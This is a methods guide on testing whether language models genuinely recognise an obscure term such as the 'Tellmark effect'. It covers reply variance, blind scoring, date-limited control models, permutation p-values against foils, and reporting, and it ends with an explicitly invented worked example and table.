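A model's reply changes from one attempt to the next, so every question needs several replies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average over n questions with K replies each:

variance = (V₁ + V₂ / K) / n

V₁ measures how much the questions' true average scores differ, and V₂ measures how much the replies to a single question vary. More replies per question reduce only V₂'s contribution to the variance. In Miller's example, where answers are right or wrong and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two replies per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. After the first ten or so replies, money is usually better spent on new foils.

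The target is a single term, so its score is uncertain. If its true recognition rate is 50 per cent, 10 independent replies give a standard error of 16 percentage points, and 40 replies give 8 points. Each foil should get as many replies as the target, because a score based on fewer replies is noisier and so more likely to rank highest or lowest by chance.

Lowering the temperature makes the replies more consistent, but it is a poor shortcut because a model with a 55 per cent chance of saying yes would always say yes at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against it unless the low temperature is the subject of the study. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that lowering the temperature also does nothing about differences between prompts or between models.

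### Score the replies blind

A scorer who hopes to find recognition may treat a vague reply about shopping as a match. To prevent this, a program should replace every name in the replies with the word "TERM", remove anything that identifies the model and shuffle the replies. The scorers should not know the claim, because if they did, they could recognize the target from a reply about prices and brand names even with its name removed.

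For each reply, the scorers record whether it treats the term as real, what main idea it gives, and which details it adds to those in the question. Two people should score the same sample separately so that the tester can report how often they agree. A language model can score the rest if people check some of its work. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the idea in each reply from the text alone, so the labels did not depend on the similarity scores they were examining.

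### Choose models that could disagree

The models should come from families with as little known shared ancestry as possible. Even then, five models may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

At least one model should have public training data, as OLMo does, so that testers can search it for the name and near spellings.

The tester also needs a model whose training data end before anyone published the concept. Such a model can't recall the concept, so if its description matches those from the other models, the agreement doesn't require recall.

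Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested how well such cut-offs hold. They trained a model called TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, then asked it and several other historical models, including talkie, about 1,744 events. The models gave the correct year and other correct information for at most 0.1 per cent of the events after their cut-offs. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, the figure was at most 0.9 per cent.

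Luo and colleagues traced one of the few leaks, TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running publication that had passed the date filter because its catalogue date was the year the series began. A surprising success by a date-limited model should therefore prompt a search of its training data.

If such a model doesn't recognise something, that is weaker evidence. Even for events before its cut-off, TypewriterLM met the stricter standard at most 6.2 per cent of the time and talkie 34.5 per cent. If neither described the Tellmark effect, the most likely reason would be that they have little information about anything so obscure.

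A cut-off of 1913 is also too early for most modern concepts. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cut-offs from 2000 to 2024, although the largest has only 4 billion parameters. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes instruction-following versions whose pre-training text and sample instructions both predate the cut-off. A modern model fine-tuned on old books does not qualify, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) notes, because it still contains what it learned before fine-tuning.

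For a recently coined concept, an older open model is a simpler choice, because a model cannot have trained on text written after its release. The release date is a safer guide than the developer's stated cut-off date, which is unreliable and may cover only pre-training, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Someone who invented a term in 2026 can download a model released in 2025 and run it without web access. The owner of the old note has a harder problem, because the date on the note shows only that the term existed by then, and the term may be much older.

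### Rank the target among the foils

The main measure should compare descriptions from different families. For each item i, the tester converts the descriptions into embeddings, with the name masked, and calculates

S(i) = average of cos(a, b) over all pairs of descriptions a and b of item i from different families

The Tellmark effect gets one score and so does every foil. If the target is no different from the foils, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This is a permutation test, and its p-value is the chance of a rank at least this high if that assumption holds:

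p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of foils and b is the number that score at least as high as the target. If the target outscores every foil, p is 1/20 = 0.05 with 19 foils and 1/200 = 0.005 with 199. A tester who wants a p-value below 0.05 therefore needs more than 19 foils, however large the target's lead.

The added 1 stands for the target itself. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving it out makes results look too strong. In their example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Without the added 1, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero, even if no gene has any effect.

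The same problem arises when users try many terms. If someone tests ten unrelated invented terms, each against its own 19 foils, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one ranks first by luck. Reporting only that term, with p = 0.05, would be misleading.

### Why a tiny p-value can mean little

A p-value depends on the baseline the tester chooses. If the baseline is "no similarity at all", almost any set of replies will appear significant, because replies to the same question share a subject, a language and usually a format.

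*Artificial Hivemind* compared replies to the same prompt with replies to different prompts, which have a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. To measure how much the choice of baseline matters, Schaeffer and colleagues examined replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, the original study's main threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

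Models' replies are also often very similar when they are supposed to be original. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), models read papers about AI for materials science and proposed new hypotheses based on them. Among replies based on the same paper, the average similarity was 0.72 between replies from one model and 0.64 between replies from different companies' models.

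Suppose the descriptions of the Tellmark effect have an average similarity of 0.70. Compared with 0.11, this would give a very small p-value, but descriptions of the Corvane effect might score 0.70 too. The convergence report by viniburilux gives a p-value below 10⁻⁷ but mentions no foils, so it could have this problem.

Counting 200 replies from one model as 200 independent observations can also make a p-value far too small, because the replies share that model's tendencies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that this mistake is easy to miss because the estimate stays the same while its standard error shrinks and the p-value falls.

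The formula for the effective number of models also gives the size of this error, with n as the number of replies per model and r as the correlation between those replies. If r is 0.6, 1,000 replies from five models, 200 from each, are equivalent to about 8 independent replies. Treating all 1,000 as independent makes the standard error 11 times too small. A difference of one standard error, which chance produces about a third of the time, would then look like 11 standard errors, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁷.

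Statisticians can correct for such clusters, but the usual corrections need about 50 of them. *GYROval* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 8 to 12 per cent, instead of the intended 5, for panels of 11 to 20 models. The permutation test avoids this problem because each item has only one score, however many replies went into it. The result applies only to the models tested.

### An invented example

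Suppose the handwritten note is dated 2003. The tester records the claim about three families and the requirement that the Tellmark effect beat two sets of foils, 199 general ones and 19 that end in "mark", with p at or below 0.05 against each. The list also includes 20 rare real terms. The tester uses programs to query current GPT, Claude, Gemini and OLMo models without web search, and a small model trained on data up to 2000 is the date control.

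Each model answers four questions about each item, ten times each, in separate conversations. The questions are the open question, the question about existence, the question about who first described the term and when, and the leading question about prices and brand names. Each has only one wording, to keep the example short. With 239 items and five models, that makes 47,800 short replies. Two scorers who have never heard of the note check a masked sample.

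The table gives made-up results for the four current models.

| Measure | Tellmark effect | Average foil | Foils at or above the target | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the term as real (open question) | 60% | 28% | 17 of 199 | 0.09 |
| Says that the term exists | 35% | 15% | 21 of 199 | 0.11 |
| Similarity between families, general foils | 0.79 | 0.70 | 3 of 199 | 0.02 |
| Similarity between families, "mark" foils | 0.79 | 0.77 | 7 of 19 | 0.40 |

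The models' agreement about the Tellmark effect is not unusual compared with their agreement about other names with the same ending. They also describe the Fennmark effect, for example, as something to do with brands and shoppers. Someone who used only the general foils would report a success, because the models' descriptions of the Tellmark effect are more alike than their descriptions of nearly all those foils (p = 0.02).

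The answers to the other questions support the same conclusion. The models accept the leading description 80 per cent of the time for the Tellmark effect and 71 per cent of the time for the average foil. When asked who first described the effect, they give several names and years, and no two families agree on any of them. The date control gives answers about trademarks for both the Tellmark and the Fennmark effects.

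The claim fails because the plan required the target to beat both sets, and it did not. The models agree about the Tellmark effect, but the ending "mark" is enough to explain their agreement. The term could still have been in their training data. The models gave a correct name or year for only 30 per cent of the rare real terms, so the test would often miss a term that they had seen a few times.

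The verdict would have been different if most of GPT's replies and most of OLMo's replies to the open question had included the detail that the first study involved 212 shoppers in Leeds, and no model's replies had included it for any foil. Neither the ending "mark" nor the question supplies that number. The next step would be to search OLMo's data for the number as well as the name, since the source might use another name for the effect.

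### From results to explanations

The table shows which explanations each result would leave open. Several rows can apply at once.

| Result | Explanations still standing | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The target scores like the foils, and rare real terms score higher | Readiness to answer and plausibility; exposure too slight to show | Drop the claim of special recognition |
| The target and the rare real terms both score like the foils | Any, because the test cannot detect rare terms | Use stronger models or better questions |
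| The target beats general foils but not foils with the same parts | Plausibility of the parts | Test other names with those parts |
| Recognition appears only with leading questions, for foils too | Suggestion by the prompt | Check what the original user asked |
| The target beats both sets on open questions, but the details vary | Slight exposure to the name, a common human error, or poor matching | Repeat with new foils and search for near spellings |
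| Several families give the same unsupplied detail, which an older text contains | Recall of that text or a copy; shared post-training data | Check each model's dates and search for copies |
| Only models with a known link give the same detail | Shared post-training data, or training on another model's output | Add models without that link |
| The date-limited model gives the same description | Plausibility of the parts, an earlier source, or a leak in its data | Put the foils to it and search its data |
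| Unrelated models give the same unsupplied detail, never for foils, and no search finds a source | A paraphrase, translation or private source that the search missed; something not on the list | Ask another team to repeat the test with new foils |

Only the result in the last row would be hard to explain, and even then the tester should first suspect a missed source. For the date-limited model, the interpretation depends on how specific the description is. If the description only linked the effect to brands, the name would be enough to explain it, but if it mentioned 212 shoppers in Leeds, the tester should look for an earlier publication or a leak.

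### What to publish

Other people should be able to rescore the replies and repeat the test. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends reporting the wording of every prompt, the models' version identifiers and access dates, the sampling settings, the number of runs, and the raw replies. Exact versions matter because companies update their models without notice.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed copy of GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item reporting checklist. In it, the researchers disclose that the names they used to request the models may later point to other versions, and that they kept the full text of replies for only some batches. Losing that text would be a serious problem in a test of recognition, because nobody could check afterwards whether the models had agreed on a number or only on a theme.

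A report on the Tellmark effect should also include the dated plan, the complete list of foils with reasons for any exclusions, the scorers' original sheets, and every other term the user or the tester tried. It should include the replies that first prompted the claim, marked as such and left out of the analysis.

Once the report is public, later models may recognize its foils, as with "cholarine", and its target. The tester can keep a spare set of foils secret and publish only its hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. Nothing similar can protect the target, so anyone who wants to repeat the test later will need models that predate the report. At least one of the original models should therefore have weights that people can download and keep.
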